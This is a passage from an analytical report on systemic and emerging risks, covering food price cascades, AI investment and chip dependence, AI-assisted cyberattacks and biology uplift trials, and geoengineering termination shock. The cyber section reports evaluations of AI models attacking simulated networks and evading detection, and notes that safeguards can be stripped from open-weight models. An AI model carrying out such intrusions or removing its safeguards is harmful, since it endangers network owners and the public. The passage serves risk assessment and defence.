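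| The war cut supplies of both grain and gas | Common trigger | Good: trade fell when ports closed and pipelines carried less |
| Expensive gas made fertiliser expensive | Domino effect | Good: gas is both its raw material and a large part of its cost |
| Expensive fertiliser reduced harvests worldwide | Domino effect | Poor: weather and farmers' existing stocks also affected yields |
| Extreme weather raised food prices | Common stress | Good for particular crops, poor for its share of the world price |
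| Export bans raised prices and encouraged more bans | Feedback | Good for the first half, weaker for the second |
| Food prices caused political unrest | Domino effect | Poor as a sole cause: debt, fuel shortages and misrule were often present too |
| Climate change caused the pandemic | A stress producing a trigger | Poor: warming may make such outbreaks likelier, but the origin of this one is disputed |

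The evidence is strongest for links with a physical or contractual mechanism, such as gas becoming fertiliser or a closed port stopping a ship. It weakens as a chain gets longer and people have more choices about how to respond. The export bans are an exception, because they are a choice governments make, yet Homer-Dixon and colleagues report that such bans also amplified the price rise of 2008. A government that bans exports to protect its own consumers passes the shortage to importing countries and gives the next exporter a stronger reason to do the same.

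World food prices recovered faster than we would expect in a runaway failure. In July 2022 Russia and Ukraine agreed, through the UN and Turkey, to let grain ships leave Ukrainian ports, and by December the FAO's food price index had fallen to about 132, slightly below its level in January. In the model's terms, the ball had returned to its valley. Hunger did not fall with prices, and cheaper wheat on the world market does little for a family that has lost its income or whose currency has lost its value. The episode is good evidence of simultaneous stresses and a cascade, but weak evidence that the world food system is close to a lasting change of state.

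### AI investment, credit, electricity and chips

No general crisis has yet spread between AI investment, credit, electricity and chips. The evidence here is about how much each system depends on the others. That dependence is a reason for concern, but we can infer little from it about how likely a failure is.

Spending on AI infrastructure is large enough to matter outside the technology industry. In December 2025 the Bank of England cited industry estimates that this spending could exceed $5 trillion over five years. The Bank expected about half of that to come from outside the companies' own cash flow, mainly as debt. If so, lenders would provide most of about $2.5 trillion, and their repayment would depend at least partly on future AI revenue.

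Electricity is another requirement. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites a McKinsey projection that data centres worldwide will need 171 to 219 gigawatts by 2030, up from about 60 in 2023, with AI accounting for around 70% of the capacity. The projection is rough, since its stated growth rate of 19 to 22% a year would bring 60 gigawatts to between 203 and 241 by 2030. On either estimate, demand would roughly triple or quadruple in seven years, which would make electricity a limit on how fast data centres could start to earn money.

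Chips are the most concentrated part of the AI supply chain. By common estimates, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about nine-tenths of the world's most advanced chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of the processors that train large AI models. Three firms, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, make nearly all the high-speed memory these processors need. These companies are hubs in Haldane's sense, since many buyers depend on each of them and none could be replaced quickly.

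The American stock market has become concentrated too. The Bank of England noted in October 2025 that the five largest companies made up close to 30% of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, the highest share in 50 years. Markets are also linked across borders. Christopher Collins, a researcher at the Cascade Institute, argues that SK Hynix's listing on the American Nasdaq exchange ties American portfolios to swings in the Korean market, according to a summary on the institute's *Polycrisis* page. The listing does create such a link, but its strength depends on how many shares Americans hold.

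The rapid construction of data centres puts a common stress on the financial, electricity and chip industries, because it uses up credit, generating capacity and chip production at the same time. A domino effect could begin if an AI company earned less than expected and cancelled its data centres. The firm building them would then fail to repay its loans, and the lenders would cut credit to other customers. It could also begin with a power shortage that left finished data centres idle while their owners still owed interest.

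The feedback works through share prices. While investors expect AI to be profitable, share prices rise, so companies can raise money cheaply and order more chips. Those orders increase chip makers' earnings, which seems to confirm the investors' expectations. Some of the money also circulates between the same firms. In September 2025, for example, Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which uses many Nvidia chips. This can be sensible for both companies, but it means that a fall in one's prospects would reduce the other's orders and investments. The process could then reverse, with falling share prices making it harder for companies to raise money and buy chips.

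In October 2025 the Bank of England said the risk of a sharp fall in markets had increased, and Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), compared share valuations with those of the internet boom 25 years earlier. In January 2026 the IMF named a reassessment of what AI can deliver as one of the main risks to world growth. These warnings concern a vulnerability, but markets can stay vulnerable for years or adjust without a crisis.

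There are also good reasons to expect a fall to be contained. About half of the planned spending would come from the cash flow of very profitable companies, which could lose a great deal without defaulting. A fall in share prices makes shareholders poorer, but it is not a default, so it does not start the chain of defaults in the bank model. The Nasdaq index fell by more than three-quarters when internet shares collapsed after 2000, yet the American recession of 2001 was mild. Banks also hold more capital than they did in 2008, and central banks have experience with emergency lending.

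A slump would relieve some of the stresses. If companies cancelled data centres, electricity and chips would become cheaper for everyone else, and new power lines would still be useful. A similar stabilising feedback brought the oil price down in 2008.

The argument that a crisis would stay contained is weaker where companies have borrowed instead of using cash. It also depends on lenders facing different risks, which is doubtful when so many of them finance the same kind of building, filled with the same processors, for the same few tenants. Processors lose value faster than buildings or power lines, so a lender who seized them after a default might recover little. Much of the evidence needed to settle this is private, including the terms of loans made outside banks and the guarantees that large technology companies have given to smaller ones.

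A break in chip supply would be harder to contain than a fall in share prices. If a war, a blockade or a severe earthquake stopped production in Taiwan, makers of cars, phones and medical equipment would run short of chips along with AI companies, and shares and loans that depended on chip deliveries would lose value. Central banks could keep lenders open with emergency credit, but they could not replace the lost chips. Factories for the most advanced chips take years to build and equip, so governments and companies would have to ration existing stocks in the meantime.

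## Familiar hazards under new conditions: cyberattacks and biological weapons

A familiar hazard can become much more dangerous when the conditions around it change. The International Risk Governance Council's *The Emergence of Risks* (2010) defines an emerging risk as one that is new, or a familiar one that becomes apparent in new or unfamiliar conditions. Cyberattacks and biological weapons are both familiar. Malicious software has circulated since the 1980s, and several states ran biological weapons programmes in the twentieth century. Progress in AI is a new condition for both, but the evidence so far shows a much larger effect on cyberattacks.

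A risk can "become apparent" because it has grown or because somebody has noticed it. IRGC has since changed its wording to a familiar risk "under new context conditions", which is closer to the first meaning. The difference matters for interpreting evidence, because a rise in reported software flaws may mean either that software has become worse or that researchers have better tools for finding existing flaws.

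### The factors that make a risk emerge

The IRGC lists twelve factors that help risks emerge, and Cleeland's *Contributing Factors to the Emergence of Systemic Risks* sorts them into three levels. Scientific unknowns, loss of safety margins, positive feedback and varying susceptibilities mainly concern the structure of systems. Conflicts over interests and values, social change and technological advances concern society. The remaining five concern the decisions of people and organisations: poor communication, unequal access to information, perverse incentives, malicious motives, and harms that appear too slowly for managers to notice or care about. Five of the twelve matter most for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

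- **Technological advances** create risk when research, monitoring and regulation do not keep up with them. IRGC adds that overly strict rules can hold back useful inventions.
- **Malicious motives** are as old as humanity, but connected infrastructure lets one person's malice reach many more victims.
- **Loss of safety margins** brings a system closer to overload. Suppose a hospital's computer staff can install 100 security updates a month and 80 arrive. If better tools for finding flaws raise the number to 130, the backlog grows by 30 a month, although the staff work as well as before.
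- **Positive feedback** amplifies a change. A ransomware gang can spend its ransoms on better tools and more staff, and then attack more victims.
- **Varying susceptibilities** mean that the same hazard harms some people far more than others. A hospital with old equipment may suffer badly from an attack that a large bank would barely notice.

Cleeland explains that organisations let their margins shrink because shareholders and taxpayers press managers to cut spare capacity, which costs money and helps only in an emergency.

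A diagram in IRGC's *The Emergence of Risks* also shows how factors combine to produce a risk. None of its ten factors, labelled A to J, is enough alone, but any of five combinations is: A, B and E; A, B, C and D; C, E, F and G; C, E, H and I; and C, E and J. Removing J blocks one combination, removing E blocks four, and removing both C and E blocks all five.

These factors, like the stresses in the earlier model of crises, are broad enough to fit almost any past disaster, so the list is more useful as a checklist than as an explanation. Estimating how much a new technology changes a particular danger requires examining more closely what an attacker has to do.

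### Harms that need every step to succeed

Many deliberate harms require a chain of steps, and failure at any one stops the attempt. A burglar has to choose a house, get in, find something valuable, get away and sell it. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing them all is the product of the chances of completing each one. The table shows this for chains of five steps.

| Five-step chain | Chance of completing it |
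|---|---|
| Every step at 50% | 3.1% |
| One step certain, the others at 50% | 6.3% |
| Every step at 80% | 33% |
| Every step at 50%, with up to three tries at each | 51% |
| Four steps at 90%, one at 5% | 3.3% |
| Four steps certain, one at 5% | 5% |
| Four steps at 90%, one at 50% | 33% |

Making one of the 50% steps certain doubles the attacker's chance of success, while raising every step to 80% multiplies it by more than ten. A tool that helps somewhat with every step can therefore be more dangerous than one that completely solves one step.

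The last three rows describe a chain with one very hard step. Making the four easy steps certain to succeed raises the attacker's overall chance only from 3.3% to 5%, while help with the hard step raises it tenfold. An analyst who knows that AI helps with four of the five steps, but not which four, cannot tell whether the danger has grown a little or a lot.

Retries matter just as much. Someone who can try each step three times, with a 50% chance of success each time, will get through a given step 87.5% of the time and through the whole chain about half the time. Retrying helps only if a failed attempt sets the person back little and doesn't alert anyone who could stop the next one.

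The steps in a real attack are seldom independent, because some attackers are better at all of them. Suppose half of all attackers succeed at each step 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The average success rate at each step is still 50%, but the average for a five-step chain is 29.5%, compared with 3.1% if the steps were independent. Nearly all the successes come from the skilled half. A technology that made unskilled attackers skilled would therefore nearly double the number of successes, even if it did nothing for those who were already skilled.

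Defenders can use the same arithmetic. Adding an independent barrier that stops half of all attempts, at any step in the chain, halves the attacker's chance of success. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, traces such chains step by step from an AI model's capabilities to an event and its consequences, so that analysts can find measures for each stage. Chin uses "hazard" to mean the model's capabilities, whereas here it means the attack or the pathogen.

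### WannaCry and the time available to patch

On 12 May 2017 a program called WannaCry spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, encrypting files and demanding payment. It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England, although the National Audit Office found no evidence that the attackers had targeted the health service. The Department of Health and Social Care later estimated that the attack cost the service £92 million, with about £20 million in lost care and emergency computer support during the attack and £72 million spent on restoring systems and data afterwards.

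The hardest step in the WannaCry attack was finding a flaw in Microsoft Windows and writing a program to exploit it. The US National Security Agency had already done that work, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the program in April 2017. The leak turned a familiar kind of attack into a worldwide one. The British and American governments blamed North Korean hackers, but many groups could have used the program once it was public.

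Fifty-nine days before the attack, Microsoft had released an update that removed the flaw. The affected hospitals had not installed it or were running versions of Windows that no longer received routine updates. The health service's vulnerability had built up over years. Luckily, one researcher stopped most of the spread within hours by registering a web address that the program checked before it ran.

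Attackers have become much faster at exploiting software flaws, and most of that change came before AI could carry out attacks. The security company Mandiant estimated that the average time between a patch's release and the first known attack on the flaw it fixes fell from 63 days in 2018–2019 to 5 days in 2023. Verizon reported in 2024 that organisations took about 55 days to patch half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting.

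Together these figures suggest that a typical organisation left a serious flaw open for about 50 days after attacks began. If AI let attackers start after one day instead of five, the gap would grow to only 54 days. AI adds more danger by letting attackers exploit more flaws and reach more organisations during that period than by letting them start sooner.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now advises organisations to patch within hours rather than days, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). That would close most of the gap, but it leaves less time for testing, which organisations normally do because a faulty patch can stop the systems it is meant to protect. The Paypers' *EU Commission confirms AI-driven cyberattack* (2026) reports that technology experts blamed hurried patching for grounding aircraft across the United States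 for several hours and for outages in banking and Microsoft applications. This is the experts' view, not an official finding, but it fits IRGC's account of lost safety margins, in which action against one risk can worsen another.

Patching also addresses only one of the ways attackers get in. ITPro's *Foreign states ramp up cyber attacks on EU* reported in October 2025 that phishing, the use of deceptive messages, accounted for about 60% of initial intrusions and software flaws for 21.3%, according to the EU's cybersecurity agency. AI helps attackers with phishing too, because it can write convincing messages in any language and tailor them to the victim.

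### What AI models can do in simulated attacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, builds simulated computer networks for them to attack. One of these, The Last Ones, is a company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take human experts 20 hours.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* described the first complete success. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10. The newer version also finished 3 of 10 attempts on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial controls that no model had completed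 before.

Under the chain model, a small improvement could produce such a jump. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, raising the success rate at each step from 96.3% to 98.4% would double the share of attempts that finish, from 30% to 60%. The steps were probably not equally hard, since the seven failed attempts in April completed about 18 steps on average, and equal difficulty would predict about 12. This suggests that a few difficult steps late in the chain stopped the model. If so, most of the improvement may have come at those steps.

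AISI also measures progress by how long the tasks that models can complete would take human experts. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which raised the implied annual increase in task length from a factor of about 2.8 to about 5.9. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though AISI could not tell whether they marked a new trend or a single jump.

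These measurements have become less precise as models have improved. The longest task takes experts 12 hours and only six take 8 hours or more, so the best models complete nearly all of them. AISI also limits how much text a model may process on each task, which makes results comparable over time but understates what the newest models can do. The direction of the trend is much better established than its exact rate, although the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is omitted.

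The larger weakness of the spring tests was that no security staff defended the networks and the models faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI therefore built a harder network called Zero Energy, with modern protections and no deliberately planted attack route. Help Net Security reported in December 2026 that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over the network's research systems in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

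AISI spent five months building and securing the network, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, an attacker could make a hundred attempts for less than $17,000, so even a method that usually failed would be affordable.

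AISI called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because a larger budget, better software around the model or human guidance could have improved it. But other features of the test made the attack easier than a real one would be. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and one important Windows protection, and no human or AI defenders responded. A mistake in a router's settings also let the models reach internal services without breaking into the outward-facing machines.

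Outside testing suggests that evading detection may now be the step that limits attackers most. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an evaluation by a security company, found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but its attacks on fully hardened targets failed. It scored 52% on evading detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If this step is necessary and its success rate stays near 50%, perfecting every other step cannot raise an attacker's overall success rate much above 50%. This limit protects only networks where someone is watching and can respond, and Zero Energy had no one to do so.

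Peter Haigh, a senior technical officer at the NCSC, likewise said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help, given the security he commonly sees. His judgement is about ordinary organisations, many of which have weaker protection than the simulated network had.

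### Attacks and defences in 2026

By late 2026, several governments had said that attackers used AI against them. The European Commission detected an intrusion on 22 October and temporarily took several applications offline. Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the attack was "AI generated" and used a publicly available tool. In November, Canada found a breach in an export-permit system, and an attack disrupted Britain's welfare and pensions department, according to ETV Bharat's *Canadian Government Detects Suspected AI-Assisted Cyberattack, Warns Some Services May Go Offline* (2026). Human attackers appear to have been behind these cases, unlike the incidents earlier in 2026 in which AI agents entered real systems during tests.

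The Canadian government's explanation closely matches the definition of an emerging risk. *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (Help Net Security, 2026) quotes a government statement saying that many of the techniques and flaws were well known, but that AI helps attackers "find and use them more quickly". The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security added that AI tools can link several stages of an attack and repeat them against many targets.

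These statements are weaker evidence of what AI contributed than the laboratory tests are. They came from victims who were still investigating, and none of the victims estimated how many of the same attacks would have succeeded without AI. The known damage was also modest. Canada restored its permit system within three days, and the Commission had most of its applications running again within a month. WannaCry did more documented harm in 2017 without AI. The evidence that AI has made attackers more capable is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it has already made cyberattacks more destructive.

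Defenders can use the same models. XBOW, a company that tests security by attacking its customers' systems, found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The benefit of reading source code favours companies that keep theirs private, since attackers usually lack it. But much of the internet runs on open-source software, which both sides can read.

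Finding a software flaw protects users only once someone has written a patch and they have installed it. Defenders must repair every important flaw, because an attacker needs only one that works. AI can help people write patches faster, but this is less useful to a water company whose controllers no longer receive updates or a hospital that cannot switch off its scanners to install them. For such organisations, finding more flaws may at first only lengthen the list of known weaknesses.

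Delaying broad access to a powerful model gives defenders time. OpenAI (2026) described GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability and said the model can find previously unknown flaws when given the right tools and access. The Federation of American Scientists recommends delaying and restricting broad access to capabilities that favour attackers while strengthening the use of AI in defence. The delay ends when a comparable open-weight model appears, because anyone can download such a model and remove its safeguards.

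Haigh, citing AISI, said that open-weight models were four to six months behind the best models, so he expected open models with capabilities like Astra's during 2027. In its 2025 evaluations, AISI had found a lag of six to ten months. Four months is long enough to patch a known flaw, even at the slow rates that Verizon measured, but far too short to replace old equipment across a health service.

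### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Biological weapons have always been harder to make and use than their reputation suggests. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money and trained scientists, tried to make them in the early 1990s and is not known to have killed anyone with them. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that the sender was an experienced scientist at an army laboratory. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that practical skill was harder to acquire than money or recruits.

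A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, can explain a laboratory method, but an explanation may not be enough for someone to carry it out. Scientists learn many of their skills through practice, such as keeping a sample free of contamination or recognising healthy cells by eye. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested how far AI could replace that practice. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates.

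The researchers gave half the participants the internet alone and the other half the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and received only safety instruction. The five tasks used a harmless stand-in to represent the kinds of work involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

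Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI users had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but it fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

So few people finished that, by the researchers' calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the data from all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after the trial. It estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could be a moderate hindrance or a more than twofold improvement, though the model put the chance of some benefit at about 85%.

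AI's effect on a whole project can't be estimated by multiplying 1.4 by itself for each step, which would make a five-step project more than five times as likely to succeed. The same model's estimate for the three central tasks together was only 1.3, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. AI may help a lot with one task and not at all with the next, and people who succeed at one task often also succeed at others.

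Growing cells was also one of the easier steps. More than half of the people without AI managed it, but few of them completed the sequence of tasks. If the tasks were independent, guaranteed success at that step would have raised the group's completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The greater obstacles came later, especially in assembling DNA, where the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The trial therefore resembles the chain in the table with one very hard step, because AI helped most with a step where improvement adds least to the chance of completing the sequence of tasks.

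AI users did get further before they failed. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of AI users than of the other group completed the step in 21 cases. This may be an early sign of a later effect, since people who reach the final steps more often should eventually finish more often. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and AI users became less convinced between the second week and the eighth that the models were helping them.

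The trial could overstate or understate what a novice can do with AI. The researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and materials, and they used models without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. A real novice would have neither advantage. But the participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and their models dated from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that current models could do. There appears to be no comparable public trial of models from 2026.

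Other studies have found larger effects on planning. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, AISI found that people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus with AI as with only the internet. This is compatible with the trial, because carrying out a plan takes several steps beyond writing it. AISI also said that novices in its internal studies had succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI. This is harder to reconcile with Hong and colleagues' result, though AISI's statement doesn't show how many would have succeeded without AI.

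Most public research tests people at a computer because such studies are cheaper and safer than laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited 47 people with scientific training and programming experience and 10 from fields such as English and philosophy, and gave them eight sets of questions and computer tasks. These studies can show whether AI supplies knowledge that a novice lacks, but not whether the novice could use that knowledge in a laboratory.

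### Developers' assessments and DNA screening

AI companies have treated the danger of biological weapons as serious without claiming to have demonstrated it. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025 by treating its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology. Both companies still applied these safeguards to new models in February 2026, Anthropic to Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI to GPT-5.3-Codex.

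These decisions are weak evidence of how much danger exists. The companies rely mainly on expert judgement and tests of knowledge and planning, which measure the steps where AI is strongest. They also have an incentive to overstate the danger, because that makes a model look powerful, and to understate it, because that makes the model easier to release. The precaution is easier to defend than the estimate behind it, because wrongly refusing some biology questions does far less harm than helping to start an epidemic.

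DNA synthesis screening restricts access to custom DNA, which researchers can order from specialised companies. It means checking each order for dangerous sequences and confirming that the customer has a legitimate purpose. Screening can stop someone who already has all the necessary knowledge, whether from a university or an AI model.

Companies that produce most of the world's commercial synthetic DNA have agreed to screen their orders, but others have not, and a customer refused by one company can try a less careful one. In a test that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 2024, 36 of 38 companies filled orders that screening should have stopped. Screening that fails this often would hardly reduce an informed attacker's chance of success, though it might still deter someone less capable.

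AI can also make the screening less effective. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools for protein design could produce versions of dangerous proteins that screening software often failed to recognise. Before publishing, the team worked with the software's makers on an update, and the updated programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The researchers did not make any of the proteins, so the study did not test whether the designs were dangerous.

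The rules for selling synthetic DNA have not kept up with the science of making it, so IRGC's warning about technological advances applies here. In 2024 the US government told federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders, starting in 2025. An executive order in May 2025 called for a revised policy within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed a law that would make screening compulsory.

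### Why the same trend has changed the two hazards differently

AI has advanced in both fields, but an attacker must do different work in each. The table compares the conditions that affect how much AI can help.

| Condition | Cyberattack | Biological weapon |
|---|---|---|
| AI's role | Can carry out most steps itself | Mostly advises a person who does the work |
| Cost of a failed try | Often minutes and a few dollars | Days or weeks, materials and perhaps an infection |
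| Speed of feedback | The computer responds at once | Results take days, and the cause of a failure may be unclear |
| Outside checks | Few, and the attacker can work from another country | Suppliers, colleagues and inspectors may notice |
| Existing demand | Criminals profit and states spy | Very few groups want a disease they cannot control |

The speed of retries probably explains most of the difference. An AI model attacking a network can fail at a step, read the error message and try something else within seconds, so it can get through a long chain of steps even if each attempt has only a 50% chance of working. Participants in the biology trial could also retry as often as they liked, but each attempt used up part of their eight weeks because they had to wait for cells to grow, which even perfect advice could not speed up.

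Forecasts for the two fields were wrong in opposite directions, which supports this explanation. Hong and colleagues report that experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27% of the AI users and 12% of the others to complete the three central tasks. The experts overestimated both groups and expected a large benefit from AI, but none appeared. In cyber security, AISI shortened its estimate of the doubling time, and two models then exceeded the revised trend. People may have judged AI in both fields by what it knows, which would overstate its value for hands-on work and understate it for tasks that software can carry out itself.

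The gap between the hazards may not last. Automated laboratories let scientists send instructions to machines that handle the samples, and AI already directs some of this equipment in legitimate research. If such laboratories became common and poorly supervised, biological work would take on some of the features in the table's cyberattack column, including easier retries. Trained biologists are another reason for caution. They can recognise a model's mistakes and ask better questions than novices can, so the trial with novices is weak evidence of how much AI would help experts.

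The hazards also differ in their worst outcomes. A cyberattack can kill people by disabling a hospital, but an engineered disease could spread by itself and cause a global catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, a biological attack that would kill 10 million people has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. The expected loss is 1,000 deaths a year, and a 40% increase in the probability adds 400. As with double disasters, a century of records would be too short to detect that increase.

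Laboratory trials are one of the few ways to detect such a change before an attack, but they are slow. AISI can test a new model on a simulated network within days of receiving it, whereas Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory sessions in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time the companies had released newer models. Evidence about biological risk will therefore usually describe models that newer ones have already replaced, unless researchers start the next trial before publishing the last.

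## Latent risks, thresholds and triggers

Some dangers cannot cause harm until conditions change in a particular way. Experience from before the change is a poor guide to these dangers, because they can grow during that time without causing any accidents.

### What makes a risk latent

*A Fate Worse Than Warming?* (Tang and Kemp, 2021) examines how cooling the planet could contribute to a global catastrophe. It defines a latent risk as one that is dormant under some conditions and active under others. Tang and Kemp are most concerned about latent risks that become active after another disaster, when people are least able to cope.

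Latent risk can build up behind a river embankment. Suppose a town used to flood once every ten years on average, at a cost of 20 units each time. It then builds an embankment that fails only once in 100 years. People build houses on the low ground behind it, so a failure would now cost 500 units. The expected loss has risen from 2 units a year to 5, yet about nine decades in ten pass without a flood. Residents who judge by experience will think the town has become safer. Geographers call this the levee effect.

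Anyone who calls a risk latent should be able to name the state that would activate it, which for the town is a broken embankment. Without that requirement, the word could apply to any danger that has not yet caused harm. An asteroid impact is rare but not latent in this sense, because it does not depend on any change in the town.

### Cooling that has to continue

Stratospheric aerosol injection is a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, probably from aircraft. The particles would mask the warming from greenhouse gases without removing the gases. If the spraying stopped, the particles would fall out and the temperature would rise rapidly towards the level it would have reached without the spraying, which researchers call a termination shock. Nobody has run a programme large enough to cause one, so the evidence comes from climate models and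 volcanic eruptions.

*The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018) sets out three conditions for a termination shock: a solar geoengineering programme must be masking a lot of warming, stop suddenly, and stay off for a long time. After a sudden stop, about half of the eventual warming arrives within a decade. If the acceptable limit is 0.2 °C of extra warming per decade, a programme that provides less than 0.4 °C of cooling carries little risk of a shock. Suddenly stopping one that masked 2 °C would cause about 1 °C of warming in the first decade. To stay within the limit, its managers would have to phase it out over a century.

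Because only a long interruption does serious harm, people would have time to react. If spraying stopped, about 92% of the particles would remain after a month, and half after roughly eight months. The oceans also take time to warm. Parker and Irvine conclude that temperatures would hardly rise if spraying resumed at its original level within a few months. People would have only weeks to react with some other methods, such as brightening clouds over the sea, because those particles last only days.

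The latent risk grows with the amount of warming that the programme masks. If emissions continued, the programme would have to mask more warming every year to hold the temperature steady, so the risk would grow without showing up in temperature readings.

### The double catastrophe

Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra (2013) argued in *Double Catastrophe* that another catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, could stop a stratospheric geoengineering programme by leaving nobody able to continue it, even if everyone had a strong reason to. The survivors would then face warming of about 2 °C per decade, ten times the rate in 2013.

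Food would probably be the greatest problem. Survivors might manage without machinery and fertiliser, as people did for most of history. But a few very hot days at the wrong time can ruin a harvest, and if the climate changed every few years, farmers might not know what to plant. The scientists who could have advised them might be dead. Baum and colleagues could not rule out human extinction, but they call their account a crude sketch, since there is almost no research on how a society would cope with rapid warming after a collapse.

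How large the first disaster must be to stop the programme depends on who runs it. A local economic collapse could end one country's programme, but other countries could then restart it or phase it out slowly. If many capable countries took part, only a disaster that disabled all of them would stop it. Baum and colleagues judge that neither the Second World War nor the First World War combined with the 1918 influenza would have been large enough, because industrial countries such as the United States kept their technological capacity.

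They propose a rule for deciding whether to start spraying, which compares the probability that climate change alone permanently destroys advanced civilisation with the probability that a double catastrophe does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first probability is 0.1% over a century. Suppose also that there is a 2% chance of a disaster large enough to stop the programme, and a 10% chance that survivors who could have recovered from that disaster alone could not recover from the double catastrophe. The second probability is then 0.2%, which is higher than the first, so the rule is against spraying. If the chance of such a disaster were 0.5%, the second probability would be 0.05% and the rule would favour spraying.

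A decision about the climate therefore depends on the risks of war and disease. Scientific American's *When Global Catastrophes Collide*, a summary for general readers, concludes that researchers must study these catastrophes together to answer the question.

The rule ignores every harm from which civilisation could recover. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that it might require people to endure great climate damage to avoid a small chance of something worse. The rule also assumes that the first disaster is equally likely with and without the aerosols. They note that a cooler world might be better able to withstand pandemics and wars, or that a quarrel over the programme might start a war. Either effect could reverse the answer.

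### How likely is a termination shock?

Parker and Irvine think a termination shock from solar geoengineering is much less likely than earlier writers had assumed. In most climate modelling studies, researchers simulated a programme that masked a great deal of warming and then stopped instantly and permanently, but few had asked why that would happen. A large programme would need hundreds of aircraft, probably at many airfields, so a physical attack would have to be very well coordinated to stop it. They concede that a cyberattack might disable the whole system at once. They estimate that the equipment would cost about $50 billion and another $12.5 billion a year to operate, which several governments could afford. They argue that with spare aircraft and an agreement among a few powerful countries, the programme could survive all but the most extreme disasters.

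Tang and Kemp are concerned with those disasters. A solar storm as strong as the Carrington Event of 1859 could reach Earth in less than a day, then cut power and disrupt aviation for months. Governments would have more urgent tasks than restarting the aerosol programme, so they might not restart it in time to prevent rapid warming. This argument is plausible but untested, since Tang and Kemp found no earlier research on how a solar storm would affect such a programme.

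The two positions are closer than they appear. A few months are enough to restart a programme if the interruption affects only the programme, but may not be if the same event also disables the people and machines needed to restart it. According to both papers, a small, well-coordinated programme would carry little risk. They differ over whether governments would keep it small and well coordinated, and Tang and Kemp argue that governance would have to be nearly perfect for decades. *Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics*, a later study, still describes the seriousness and manageability of a termination shock as debated.

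Parker and Irvine have the better argument about ordinary interruptions, because the delay before warming follows from well-understood physics. Their confidence in political agreement has much less support, because countries have rarely run an expensive system together for a century without a break.

### Why the trigger is only part of the cause

If a solar storm stopped an aerosol programme, rapid warming would follow only because the programme had begun and countries had not cut their emissions while it ran. Many people would still blame the storm for the warming.

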